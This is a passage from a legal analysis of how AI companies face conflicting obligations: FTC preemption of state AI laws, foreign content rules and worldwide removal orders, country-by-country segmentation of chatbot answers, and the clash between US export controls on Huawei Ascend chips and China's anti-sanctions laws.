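The FTC could in theory demand so much disclosure that no company could provide it. Section 5 would then effectively ban adjusting the model and conflict with a state law that required the adjustment. But a deception case would be hard to win, because a landlord who knows what the model does has not been misled. The FTC would instead have to argue that the adjustment was unfair, which would require proving that it caused substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits did not outweigh it.

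ICLE's view carries particular weight because ICLE shares some of the FTC's aims. It favours uniform federal AI policy over a patchwork of state rules and thinks excessive regulation harms innovation. Yet it says it knows of no relevant state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with the FTC Act. It suggests the FTC may only have meant that compliance with state law is no defence to a deception claim, which would be useful guidance if the agency explained it properly.

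A company that dropped credit history from its model to satisfy state law, but kept advertising the model as its most accurate, could violate Section 5. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), which opposes the proposal, therefore goes too far when it argues that complying with state AI laws cannot violate Section 5. It is right on the narrower point that a law like Colorado's does not require the false advertisement.

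EPIC also worries that the FTC's threat will discourage companies from obeying state law. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other groups likewise asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. A cautious company might indeed decide that leaving a biased model alone is safest. That would protect it from the FTC's theory but could expose it to a discrimination claim in Colorado. Colorado's law provides that complying with it does not excuse a breach of any other law, and the FTC takes the same position about Section 5, so a company has to satisfy both.

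### The obstacle argument

The FTC seems to have obstacle preemption in mind when it says that a state law requiring deception would conflict with the "express purpose" of Section 5. Arnold & Porter suggest the FTC might argue that laws like Colorado's make secret distortion more likely because they pressure developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully.

This argument suits the FTC better than a claim of impossibility, because the FTC does not have to show that any company must deceive anyone. The incentive it describes is also plausible, since the screening company could quietly drop credit history and keep all its customers but might lose some by giving honest notice.

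But the company chooses whether to hide the change. Many state laws give businesses a reason to lie. A limit on pesticide residues tempts growers to falsify test results, yet nobody thinks the limit obstructs the federal ban on deception. If temptation were enough to override a state law, Section 5 would displace much ordinary state regulation. Spencer Fane warns that a future administration with different politics could use the same reasoning against state laws it disliked.

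ICLE thinks obstacle preemption fits state AI laws even less well than impossibility preemption does, because these laws do not necessarily frustrate the aims of the FTC Act. Colorado's law arguably helps Section 5 achieve its purpose, since it requires companies to tell people about automated decisions they might otherwise never discover.

The FTC could rely on the broader purpose of replacing a patchwork of state rules with a national AI framework, which it calls for. However, Section 5 prohibits deception and contains no policy of uniform AI regulation. Congress has considered blocking state AI laws, but those efforts have failed, as EPIC describes. A court that read uniformity into Section 5 would give the administration what it could not get from Congress. Caleb Nelson raises this objection to obstacle preemption in general, and it is unusually strong here.

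The administration also opposes disparate-impact liability in general, and Spencer Fane notes that the FTC's proposal refers to an executive order on the subject. But the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the federal Fair Housing Act covers disparate impacts, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. It would be strange if a state housing rule frustrated federal policy because it resembled one Congress enacted.

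### What a proposed policy statement can do

A policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can issue, according to BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026), and the FTC has only proposed this one. It describes how the agency might use Section 5. Any legal duty comes from the statute, and the FTC would have to prove a violation in each case.

The FTC's statement cannot invalidate Colorado's law either. EPIC argues that only Congress can displace state AI laws. The FTC would answer that Congress did so when it passed Section 5, and that the agency is merely explaining that law's effect. A court would have to accept this argument, and ICLE doubts that courts would defer much to the FTC's view.

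Companies should not rely too heavily on the reassuring parts of the FTC's statement. Its assurance that disclosure may avert deception does not bind future enforcement decisions. Colorado's attorney general has similarly said the state will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" of its new law. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that this policy does not bind future enforcement decisions either.

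The FTC does not appear to have finalised or withdrawn the proposal by early December 2026, and no court appears to have ruled on its preemption theory. xAI's April 2026 lawsuit against Colorado raises different issues. The Justice Department joined it, arguing that the 2024 law forced developers to discriminate and so violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Disclosure would not cure that problem if it existed. A law that forced the screening company to score applicants differently because of their race could be unconstitutional even if every landlord knew about it. None of the three versions in the example does this.

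The lawsuit could still delay the new law. PPC Land reports that in April the court barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the 2024 law, or any law amending it, until the state had finished writing its rules and the court had ruled on the challenge. Arnold & Porter explains that the court did not decide whether the law was valid. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the case might postpone the replacement too. Colorado published draft rules in October, and in late November Zweifel-Keegan's *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules* (2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the starting date.

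In the meantime, Arnold & Porter advises developers to be able to show that they changed a model's outputs for legitimate, disclosed reasons. The screening company could do this by keeping its test results for all three versions and telling landlords which one it sells and why.

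## Content rules that differ by country

On 21 August 2025, almost a year before the FTC's proposal about state AI laws, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and X. He warned that censoring Americans to satisfy a foreign government might be an unfair or deceptive practice under Section 5. He named the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) and the UK's Online Safety Act, which both require online services to deal with illegal content. He also warned against weakening encryption at a foreign government's request.

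Companies that operate in Europe and Britain have to obey those laws there. Whether they can also satisfy Ferguson depends on which users he had in mind.

### What the letters object to

In the text the FTC published, Ferguson argued that Americans do not expect companies to censor them "to appease a foreign power", so a company that does this without prominently explaining why may deceive them. He also wrote that it might be unfair to apply foreign legal requirements "to consumers outside of that foreign jurisdiction".

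He was therefore objecting to the single worldwide policy. He suspected that companies would apply European rules to everyone because it was easier, even when the foreign government had not required it. He did not ask anyone to disobey European law in Europe. His complaint would apply to a platform that hides a post from users in Ohio because German law bans it, but not to one that hides the post only from users in Munich.

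If the company bans the post everywhere under its own rules, it is not applying a foreign requirement, even if German law also bans the post. So the FTC would have to prove why the company adopted the rule, which would be hard when a global policy has several sources.

The letters also have little binding force. Ferguson wrote mostly about what "might" be unlawful, and IAPP's *A view from DC*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, says his use of Section 5 rests on "novel legal theories". The demands on companies would contradict each other only if European or British law dictated what they show Americans, although the law firm Skadden's *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms* (2025) calls the demands "competing and contradictory".

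### Which users the European and British laws cover

The DSA applies to services offered to people and businesses in the EU, wherever the provider is based. It does not itself define illegal content; national law mostly does, as Virkkunen (2026) explained in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*. Article 9, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 2 (Art. 4 — 10)*, limits the territorial reach of a removal order to what is "strictly necessary to achieve its objective". When American politicians objected to the DSA in 2025, Virkkunen replied that it "applies exclusively within the European Union", according to LaPresse's *Digital EU at US Congress* (2025).

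Staff of the House Judiciary Committee (2025) dispute this and call the DSA a censorship tool. Ferguson quoted their claim that it gives companies an incentive to censor speech outside Europe too, which may well be true. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *A Primer on Cross-Border Speech Regulation and the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), written by a former Google lawyer, explains that platforms usually have one set of speech rules because it is simpler, cheaper and less prone to error. But a company that extends a European rule to Ohio to save money does so by choice, because here, as with Colorado's law, the incentive is not a legal duty.

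The DSA's vaguest duty, which requires very large services to assess and reduce "systemic risks", leaves more room for argument. A regulator could claim that posts visible only outside Europe increase risks inside it. The Stanford primer accepts that future enforcers might try this, though the statute's wording and Virkkunen's statements would weaken their case.

British law is more explicit. Section 8 of the UK Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) limits the duties of services where users share content to the "design, operation and use of the service in the United Kingdom". Duties concerning users extend only to the service as it affects users in the UK. A Californian company with many British users must obey the Act, but it can do so without changing what Californians see.

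Both laws reach AI chatbots mainly through web search. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reports that ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be designated this way. According to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties that follow, such as assessing how the service spreads illegal content or harms minors.

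It is not yet clear how much of ChatGPT those duties cover. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that 159.1 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function but many conversations involve no search. They think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess.

*AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), by the British regulator Ofcom, explains that the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot if it lets users share content with one another, searches several websites or databases, or can generate pornography. Ofcom has no power over a chatbot that does none of these things. According to CREATe, a research centre in Glasgow, Ofcom investigated the social network X early in 2026 over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, but decided against investigating the company behind the standalone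 Grok app.

Parliament has since given ministers power to close this gap. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) describes it as a power to impose duties about harm "to UK users", so the new rules should have the same territorial limit. The government opened a consultation in December 2026 and plans to put regulations before Parliament in 2027, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The Act that grants this power also creates an offence of developing or supplying chatbots that generate certain prohibited content, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*. If the offence covers development itself, blocking the content for British users might not be enough to comply.

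### Google v. Equustek

Some courts order companies to remove content worldwide. Equustek, which makes networking devices for industrial equipment, sued its former distributor, Datalink, in British Columbia, alleging that Datalink had used its trade secrets to build a rival product. Datalink left the province, disobeyed court orders and kept selling through a changing set of websites. Google had no part in the wrongdoing, but its search results led buyers to those sites. In June 2014 a judge ordered Google to remove the sites from its results worldwide because Datalink made most of its sales outside Canada.

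The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order in 2017. Justice Abella added that Google could ask for a change if it had evidence that complying would break another country's laws, for example by interfering with freedom of expression.

A month later Google sued Equustek in federal court in California. Equustek did not defend the case, and by December Judge Davila had ruled that nobody could enforce the Canadian order in the United States. He relied on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating a search engine as the publisher of other people's content. In his view, the order undermined the statute's policy goals and threatened free speech on the global internet.

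Google took this ruling back to the Supreme Court of British Columbia and lost. In *Equustek Solutions Inc. v. Jack* (2018), Justice Smith found "no suggestion that any U.S. law prohibits Google from de-indexing those websites". American law left Google free to list the sites or not, and the Canadian order took away that choice. Justice Smith said the answer would be different if Datalink had obtained an American order requiring Google to link to its sites.

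Smith was right about American law. Section 230 limits what courts may do to Google but does not require Google to list anything, so Google could delist as Canada ordered without breaking American law. American law even protects that decision. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), democracy activists in the United States sued China's main search engine for hiding their website at the Chinese government's request. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society explains that Baidu won because the First Amendment let it exclude speech from its results, even to please Beijing.

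Smith's reading of Abella's exception is easier to dispute. She had mentioned interference with freedom of expression, and a lower appeal court had said that Canadian judges should not offend another country's "core values". Google argued that the exception therefore covered more than orders that would require it to break a law. Smith disagreed, but added that Google would lose anyway, because Davila had declined to decide whether the order violated the First Amendment and had heard only one side. On Google's reading, a Canadian order could be set aside because it frustrated American policy. That would be an obstacle test between two countries, where no Supremacy Clause determines whose policy prevails.

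The California ruling stopped American courts from enforcing the Canadian order, but it gave Google little practical protection because Canadian courts could still punish the company in Canada. Similarly, the federal SPEECH Act bars American courts from enforcing many foreign defamation rulings, but a company may still comply with them. As the Stanford primer notes, the country that issues an order can threaten to arrest a platform's employees, seize its assets or cut off its access to local users.

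If American courts accepted Ferguson's unfairness theory, Google would have a better case, because Section 5 would forbid it to apply some foreign demands to Americans. That is the kind of evidence Abella invited. But a chairman's letter is weak evidence of what American law requires, and the theory is hard to reconcile with *Baidu*. Hiding a shop accused of selling stolen technology is also probably not the sort of censorship Ferguson meant.

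### How far a removal order reaches

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered worldwide removal twice in 2019. In *Google v. CNIL*, the French data protection regulator wanted Google to apply Europe's "right to be forgotten" everywhere, so that a link removed from search results in France would also be removed in Brazil and Japan. The Court held that EU law did not require this, but also did not stop a member state from ordering worldwide removal under its own law in a particular case.

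*Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* began when an Austrian politician objected to a comment calling her a "corrupt oaf" and a "traitor". The comment broke Austrian defamation law but would be legal in many other countries. The Court held that the EU law in force before the DSA did not prohibit a worldwide removal order, so whether to issue one depended on Austrian and international law. The former Google lawyer knows of no worldwide order that the Austrian courts later issued in that case.

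Facebook could satisfy an order limited to Austria by hiding the comment there, whatever other countries' laws said. A worldwide order would also affect American users, but it would still not create an impossibility. American law would permit Facebook to show them the comment without requiring it to. The result depends on both the reach of the removal duty and the kind of rule it meets abroad:

| Reach of the removal duty | The other country permits the content | The other country requires the content |
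|---|---|---|
| Its own territory | Hide it there; both laws are satisfied | Hide it in one country and show it in the other |
| Worldwide | Remove it everywhere; both laws are satisfied, though this may be an obstacle | Impossible without leaving a market |

Smith's example of an American order to link to Datalink belongs in the bottom right cell. A case involving a chatbot could belong there too. Suppose a court in one country orders a developer to stop its pharmacy chatbot from repeating an accusation that a medicine damages the liver, no matter where the user is. Another country's medicines regulator requires the chatbot to warn every buyer there of that risk. No answer to a buyer in the second country can satisfy both the court and the regulator. The developer would have to ask the court to exempt that country, as Abella invited Google to do, or withdraw the chatbot.

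Real duties to carry content are uncommon. The European Media Freedom Act comes fairly close. It requires a very large platform to give a news publisher 24 hours to reply before suspending the publisher's content under the platform's own terms, but this duty does not apply to court-ordered removals. In the United States, the First Amendment right that Baidu relied on makes such duties difficult to impose. The United States is therefore one of the countries least likely to create a true conflict, even though its speech law differs most from that of other countries.

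Worldwide orders are rare as well, partly because judges do not want foreign courts to regulate speech in their own countries. In 2024 an Australian court refused to make X delete posts worldwide that linked to footage of a knife attack. X had already blocked them in Australia, and the court held that this was enough under the statute. Brazilian courts have been more willing to issue worldwide orders, and Google has gone to court in the United States over one that the airline LatAm obtained in Brazil.

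### One request in three countries

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write two short posts for a public web page. One denies that the Holocaust happened. The other says that Chinese soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989.

In the United States, the chatbot may write both posts, since the First Amendment protects even false statements about history. German criminal law forbids denying the Holocaust in public in a way that could disturb the peace. The chat is private, but this user plans to publish the text, and a developer that knowingly helps could share the blame. A cautious developer would have the chatbot write only the post about Beijing. China's 2023 rules for public chatbots ban, among other things, content that harms the country's image or promotes ethnic hatred, and the authorities treat the 1989 killings as a forbidden subject. A chatbot sold there would have to refuse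 both posts.

No law in this example requires the chatbot to write either post. Refusing both everywhere would satisfy all three countries' laws, so the developer cannot claim that complying with all of them is impossible. But a blanket refusal would keep people in Berlin and Chicago from getting help with an accurate account of a massacre because the Chinese government dislikes it. Segmentation avoids this because the chatbot refuses each post only where the law requires it to.

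Ferguson would also see the two refusals differently. A developer that refuses to write Holocaust denial for Americans can truthfully say that it finds the material vile, but it would struggle to give any reason except Chinese law for refusing to tell them about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

### Ways of giving different answers

A developer can separate countries in several ways, alone or in combination:

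| Method | How it works | Likely mistakes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location filter | A separate program checks each answer against the rules for the user's country | Blocks a historian's question or misses a reworded denial | Writing and updating rules for each country |
| Separate system instructions | The developer adds a text for each country that the model receives before the user's message | The model ignores the text or applies it too broadly | Testing the model with every version |
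| Separate models | The developer trains a different version for each country | Training changes answers on unrelated subjects | Training, testing and maintaining every version |

A filter or an instruction is probably enough for a narrow rule such as the German one. The Chinese rules cover so many subjects that a separate model may be more reliable, but the developer then has to repeat every improvement and safety test for it. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can run any version anywhere, and only the people who offer it to users can check where those users are.

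All three methods depend on knowing the user's location. Services usually infer it from the user's internet address, but a VPN can disguise that by routing traffic through another country. When a deployer builds a chatbot on another company's model, the developer may see only the address of the deployer's server. A request from a user in Leipzig may then appear to come from Dublin. In that case, the chatbot can follow German rules only if the deployer passes on the user's location or filters the answers itself.

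Suppose 10,000 people a month ask for the post about 1989, 2,000 in China and 8,000 elsewhere. The system mistakenly places 2% of the users in China outside the country and 1% of the other users in China.

| Policy | Posts written in breach of Chinese rules | Lawful requests refused elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Write it for everyone | 2,000 | 0 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 8,000 |
| Decide by location | 40 | 80 |

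Whether those 40 posts breach the law depends on how it defines the developer's duty. The Online Safety Act requires "proportionate" measures, which allows for some leakage, and the Australian court accepted X's block even though VPNs can get around it. By 2018 Google was choosing search results by the user's location, regardless of which national version of the site the user entered. Smith called this "at best, a partial answer", mainly because most of Datalink's customers were outside Canada. But if a law required that no one in the country ever see the content, a developer could comply only by blocking VPN users or refusing everyone, and the national rule would in effect apply worldwide.

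Travellers are easier to handle because these content laws mostly follow location rather than nationality, so an American in Berlin gets the German answer. Ferguson's unfairness argument does not cover that user, who is inside the foreign jurisdiction, and a short notice giving the reason would answer his deception argument. Saved conversations are harder to handle. If the American asked for the Holocaust post in Chicago and reopens the chat in Berlin, a filter that checks only new answers will miss it.

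EU countries also have different rules on some content, such as Holocaust denial. The Commission's general position is that when content is illegal in only one member state, platforms should remove it only there. A single European setting would therefore block too much in some countries or too little in others.

### Whether segmentation helps censors

Critics of segmentation object that it makes censorship easy. Once a developer can block subjects country by country, a government can demand that it block another without affecting users elsewhere. In the 1989 example, the chatbot refuses to give an honest account to people in China, who most lack one. A company that had to choose between giving the same answer worldwide and leaving China might resist harder, and its foreign users would have a reason to complain.

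The usual reply is that uniform rules export the strictest law. A company that keeps a single policy and stays in every market has to follow the most restrictive country on each subject, so the Chinese rule about 1989 and the German rule about the Holocaust would both apply in Chicago. Platforms have already exported rules in less extreme ways. American companies long applied American copyright law worldwide, which annoyed users whose posts were lawful at home. The Stanford primer suggests that Europe may now be the larger exporter of rules. Ferguson is hostile to foreign censorship in his letters, but he pushes companies towards country-by-country filters for the same reason.

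The reply is convincing for laws like Germany's. A democratic legislature passed Germany's law, courts can review it, and Americans need not live under it. The reply is weaker for the Chinese rules, because segmentation still applies them to the people they are meant to silence. International human rights law offers a rough dividing line, since it permits considerable variation between countries' speech laws but prohibits much state censorship. A developer could segment where international law permits a restriction and stay out of markets where it does not, though staying out would also deprive people there of everything else the chatbot could tell them.

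Telling users about the restriction limits the damage in either case. When a European authority orders a platform to remove something, Article 9 of the DSA requires the platform to tell the person who posted it why, where the order applies and how to challenge it. A chatbot could likewise tell the user that local law prevents it from writing a post, instead of pretending not to know what happened. Some governments will forbid even that notice, so a developer should check for such a ban before agreeing to build the filter.

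## US export controls and Chinese law against obeying them

A chatbot can satisfy most countries' speech laws by refusing a request, but refusing is riskier when one government forbids a transaction and another punishes companies for obeying the ban. AI companies with business in China may face this conflict. On 13 May 2025, the United States warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could breach American export controls. Eight days later, China's commerce ministry warned that acting on the American warning could breach Chinese law.

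China's rule is a blocking law, like the French one in the aircraft case. Of the disputes AI companies face, its conflict with US export controls is the strongest candidate for impossibility. Whether a company really can't obey both laws depends largely on why it refuses a customer and what it has already promised that customer.

### How American law reaches a Chinese chip

The American warning came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. The warning relies on General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to sell, buy, finance, store, use, service or otherwise deal in an item they know is connected with a breach of the export regulations. The former export official Lichtenbaum explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) that a company "knows" of a breach if it is aware that one is highly probable.

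Huawei's Ascend chips are Chinese designs, but American export law also covers some foreign goods made with American technology. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) says these chips probably depend on American design software, factory equipment derived from American technology, or both. If so, someone needed a US licence to send the design files to the factory and another to send back the finished chips. BIS presumes a breach for the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and warns that other Chinese chips of similar power carry the same risk. Before using one, a company should confirm with its supplier that the United States authorised both transfers. Presumably few suppliers could confirm this, since Huawei has been under American trade restrictions since 2019.

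The guidance creates no duty of its own, but it changes a company's legal position more than the FTC's proposed statement on accuracy does. General Prohibition 10 already had legal force and applied to anyone with the necessary knowledge. A company that has read the guidance can hardly deny having that knowledge. Lichtenbaum compares the guidance to a list BIS published in 2022 of aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia in breach of export controls. That list put everyone who serviced those planes on notice.

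The Commerce Department first described any use of Ascend chips as a breach of export controls, then softened the wording to "the risks of using" them, according to The Japan Times. China's commerce ministry replied that the substance had not changed (CGTN, 2025). The ministry was mostly right, because BIS kept the presumption and the threat of fines and imprisonment. Still, a company can rebut a presumption by showing that its chips were properly licensed, and the original wording did not allow for that.

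The scope of the prohibition is also unclear. BIS officials have told industry groups that updating software on a computer with Ascend chips counts as servicing the chips if the software supports their use. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this unclear and wants BIS to explain it in writing. BIS promises not to act against anyone who obtains a chip solely to test what it can do.

### China's reply

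China's commerce ministry has warned that anyone who implements the American restrictions, or helps to enforce them, "will risk violating" Chinese law, including the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 (Wang, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*, China Daily, 2025). Article 12 forbids any organisation or individual to implement, or help implement, a foreign state's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens or organisations. According to Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War*, injured parties can sue in Chinese courts for compensation and an order to stop. Regulators can also summon a company and order it to change course.

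Both governments therefore spoke of risk. The ministry said only that the American measures "may" be discriminatory restrictions, and does not appear to have made a formal finding since. Neither the law nor its implementing rules define what it means to "implement" a foreign measure. Geopolitechs asks whether the term would cover a contract clause requiring compliance with the American guidance, or even a risk assessment prompted by that guidance.

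Chinese officials have again applied the law's language to AI. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that in October the ministry condemned a US order for federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, calling it a discriminatory restrictive measure. The spokesperson's wording would help a Chinese AI company that wanted to sue a contractor for removing its models, though it is not a ruling.

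### Two decrees and an order about oil refineries

In spring 2026 China's State Council, its cabinet, gave officials more ways to punish companies for following foreign rules. Decree 834 restricts gathering information about supply chains and allows action against foreigners whose discriminatory conduct threatens supply chain security. Decree 835 covers foreign measures that China regards as improper claims of jurisdiction beyond a country's borders. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) explains that officials can order people not to carry out such a measure, inspect companies without notice and place those who promote the measure on a "Malicious Entity List".

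China has used Decree 835 at least twice. In May and August it barred people from assisting EU subsidy investigations involving the security scanner maker Nuctech and the online retailer JD.com, according to China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026).

China's commerce ministry issued the first formal blocking order on 2 May, under separate 2021 rules. The order forbade people to recognise, implement or comply with US sanctions on five Chinese refineries accused of trading in Iranian oil. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) notes that it binds foreign nationals in China and the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, whatever those companies' global policies require.

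For AI companies, the order is evidence that China will go beyond general warnings and issue orders against specific American measures. Morrison Foerster calls the result a "genuine two-way compliance conflict" for banks, insurers and others with operations in China. But the order does not forbid anyone to follow the Ascend guidance, and the 2021 rules would be an awkward basis for an order that did forbid it. Harding (2021), in *MOFCOM Issues Order to Combat Extraterritorial Application of Foreign Laws and Sanctions*, explains that the rules mainly target secondary sanctions, which interfere with Chinese companies' business in third countries. An American rule that stops a Malaysian firm from buying Ascend chips fits that description quite well, but one that stops an American company's Shanghai office from using them fits it less well. China could use Decree 835 instead in the second case.

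As of early December 2026, China does not appear to have issued any formal order about AI chips, cloud services or AI models. The closest court case concerns ordinary semiconductors. In May, the Chinese company Wingtech sued its Dutch subsidiary Nexperia for about $1.2 billion under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, after Dutch authorities intervened in how Nexperia was run. The outcome could clarify what counts as "implementing" a foreign measure, but the case does not concern a company that refused to use a chip.

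### A request to an office in Shanghai

Suppose an American cloud company has engineers in Seattle and a subsidiary in Shanghai. A Chinese hospital group asks the subsidiary to run its language models on Ascend 910C chips. Nobody can show that the United States authorised the chips' production. Assume also that a Chinese court would treat the BIS guidance as a discriminatory restrictive measure.

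| What the subsidiary does | General Prohibition 10 | Article 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the models on Ascend chips without US authorisation | Probably breaks it | Satisfies it |
| Runs them on Ascend chips with US authorisation | Satisfies it | Satisfies it |
| Runs them on other lawful chips, with the hospitals' agreement | Satisfies it | Probably satisfies it |
| Declines because its engineers cannot maintain Ascend servers | Satisfies it | Probably satisfies it |
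| Declines because of the US guidance | Satisfies it | Probably breaks it |

Dividing the work between the two offices would not help much. BIS addressed its guidance to companies "in the United States and abroad", so the American duty also applies in Shanghai. The subsidiary, as a Chinese company, must also obey Chinese law. If the Seattle parent orders it to refuse, Clyde & Co's *Operationalizing the People Republic of China (“PRC”)’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Regime* (2026) suggests that following this group policy could expose the subsidiary to penalties in China. The parent could let an independent Chinese firm run the service, but if it kept sending that firm software updates, BIS might consider that servicing the chips.

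Chinese plaintiffs have already sued American companies' Chinese subsidiaries over American rules. In July 2023 Haiyue, a state-controlled energy company, tried to send about $40 million to a Hong Kong company through two American banks, which never completed the transfers. The US Treasury later put the Hong Kong company under sanctions, and the banks said they had frozen the money or released it to the Treasury. In early 2026 Haiyue sued both banks' Chinese subsidiaries, in Beijing and Shanghai. Morrison Foerster reports that both cases are pending.

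The last two rows of the table describe the same conduct, done for different reasons. Article 12 forbids companies to implement the American measure, but it does not require every cloud provider to offer Ascend chips. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, China's separate list of "unreliable entities" targets foreign companies that cut off Chinese ones "without commercial justifications". A provider that lacks the engineers, or would lose money on the contract, can therefore probably decline to offer the chips and satisfy both laws.

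A provider that wants the contract is in a harder position. If only its lawyers object, and only because of the BIS guidance, it has no honest commercial reason to give for refusing. Inventing one would not change why it refused, and its internal emails might reveal the real reason. This provider cannot honestly refuse in a way that satisfies both laws, although a competitor less interested in the contract could turn down the same hospitals without difficulty.

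The conflict is more serious when the subsidiary already has a contract, because the hospitals could more easily show harm if it stopped a service it had promised than if it declined to begin one. In the reported Chinese cases, foreign companies withheld something already due, such as a payment. Clyde & Co describes one in which a foreign shipping company refused to issue the document of title for goods it had loaded, because the Chinese shipper was under foreign sanctions. The Shanghai Maritime Court ordered the company to hand over the document. But a provider that signed an Ascend contract after May 2025 knew about both warnings, so it helped create the impossibility it faces.

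General Prohibition 10 covers storing and disposing of an item as well as using it. Read literally, it bars a subsidiary that already owns Ascend servers from keeping, selling or scrapping them. The subsidiary would need permission from BIS to do any of these, even if China had no blocking law.

### Telekom Deutschland's unexplained termination

European law has dealt more fully with companies that refuse without saying why. The EU's blocking statute, adopted in 1996, forbids EU companies to comply with certain American laws listed in an annex, mainly sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The annex does not include the chip controls, so the statute does not stop a European cloud provider from following the Ascend guidance.

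*Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021) concerned Telekom Deutschland's telephone and internet contracts with an Iranian state bank that had a branch in Hamburg. In November 2018, days after the United States restored its sanctions on the bank, Telekom ended the contracts without giving a reason. Its parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The bank argued that the termination was void because Telekom was obeying American sanctions.

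The EU's Court of Justice held that the blocking statute applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to do anything. A company may still end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was complying with the listed American laws, the company must prove that it had another reason. The company bears this burden because the customer can seldom see the company's files.

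If Telekom could not prove this, the Court said, a German court could declare the termination void, unless the effect on Telekom would be disproportionate. The German court had to weigh the aims of the blocking statute against the likelihood and size of Telekom's losses in the United States. It could also consider that Telekom had apparently never asked the European Commission for permission to comply with the sanctions. The statute allows the Commission to grant permission when refusing to comply would seriously damage a company's interests.

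Proportionality lets a judge soften the consequences for a company that could not obey two incompatible duties, but the duties remain incompatible. Chinese courts do not have to adopt this approach, and they do not appear to have done so in the published accounts of their cases. The Court's rule on evidence is still a useful guide to how the hospitals might argue. If the Shanghai subsidiary had praised Ascend chips in its sales material for a year and then withdrew them the week after the guidance, a judge would probably want proof of its commercial reasons.

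### Asking both governments for permission

US authorisation would remove the conflict, because the subsidiary could then serve the hospitals without breaching General Prohibition 10. Crowell's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* explains that the usual licence exceptions do not apply, so the company would need a specific waiver. BIS traditionally grants such waivers to companies that report their own export violations and need to keep handling the goods.

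Debevoise notes that companies can ask China's commerce ministry for an exemption from a blocking order issued under the 2021 rules. Geopolitechs points out that the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law has no similar waiver. Since China has issued no blocking order about Ascend chips, the cloud company may have nothing to request an exemption from. A formal order could therefore improve the company's position by allowing it to request one.

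At least one company has used an American licence to resolve an apparent impossibility. A Chinese engineering firm built an offshore module for a foreign customer and then came under sanctions. Clyde & Co reports that the customer withheld $11.86 million. The contract required disputes to be arbitrated abroad, but the Chinese firm had a ship seized as security and sued in the Nanjing Maritime Court under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. The customer then applied for a licence to pay, and the two sides settled. Geopolitechs, describing what appears to be the same case, says the customer was European, the US Treasury issued the licence and the payment went through.

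Until the customer asked, it seemed unable to obey both countries' laws, because it owed the money under Chinese law and could not pay under American law. Only by asking did it learn that the Treasury was willing to license the payment. This is a good reason to ask before pleading impossibility, as Justice Sotomayor wanted generic drug makers to do and as the Swiss company did in *Rogers*.

The cloud company should not expect the same result. Paying for finished work ends a relationship with a sanctioned firm, whereas running models on Ascend chips is what BIS wants to discourage. Lichtenbaum notes that BIS generally refuses licences for advanced chips that support Chinese AI development. Applying for a licence could also cause trouble in China. The refinery order forbids people even to "recognise" the American sanctions, and if China issued a similar order about chips, asking for American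 permission might look like recognition. It is somewhat reassuring that the Nanjing court evidently did not object to the customer's application.

Clyde & Co recommends contracts that oblige both sides to seek exemptions from whichever law causes the problem. It advises against clauses that require compliance with all foreign sanctions, because a Chinese court may consider such a clause unlawful.

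If BIS refuses the company's application, the company can still decline new Ascend business where it has real commercial grounds. But if it signed a contract before the guidance and would otherwise want to perform that contract, the company apparently cannot satisfy both laws while it stays in China, provided that Chinese courts treat the guidance as the ministry suggested. American judges would probably not excuse the company for following Chinese law. Geopolitechs expects the US government to invoke national security and courts to side with the government.

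### Whether leaving China would help

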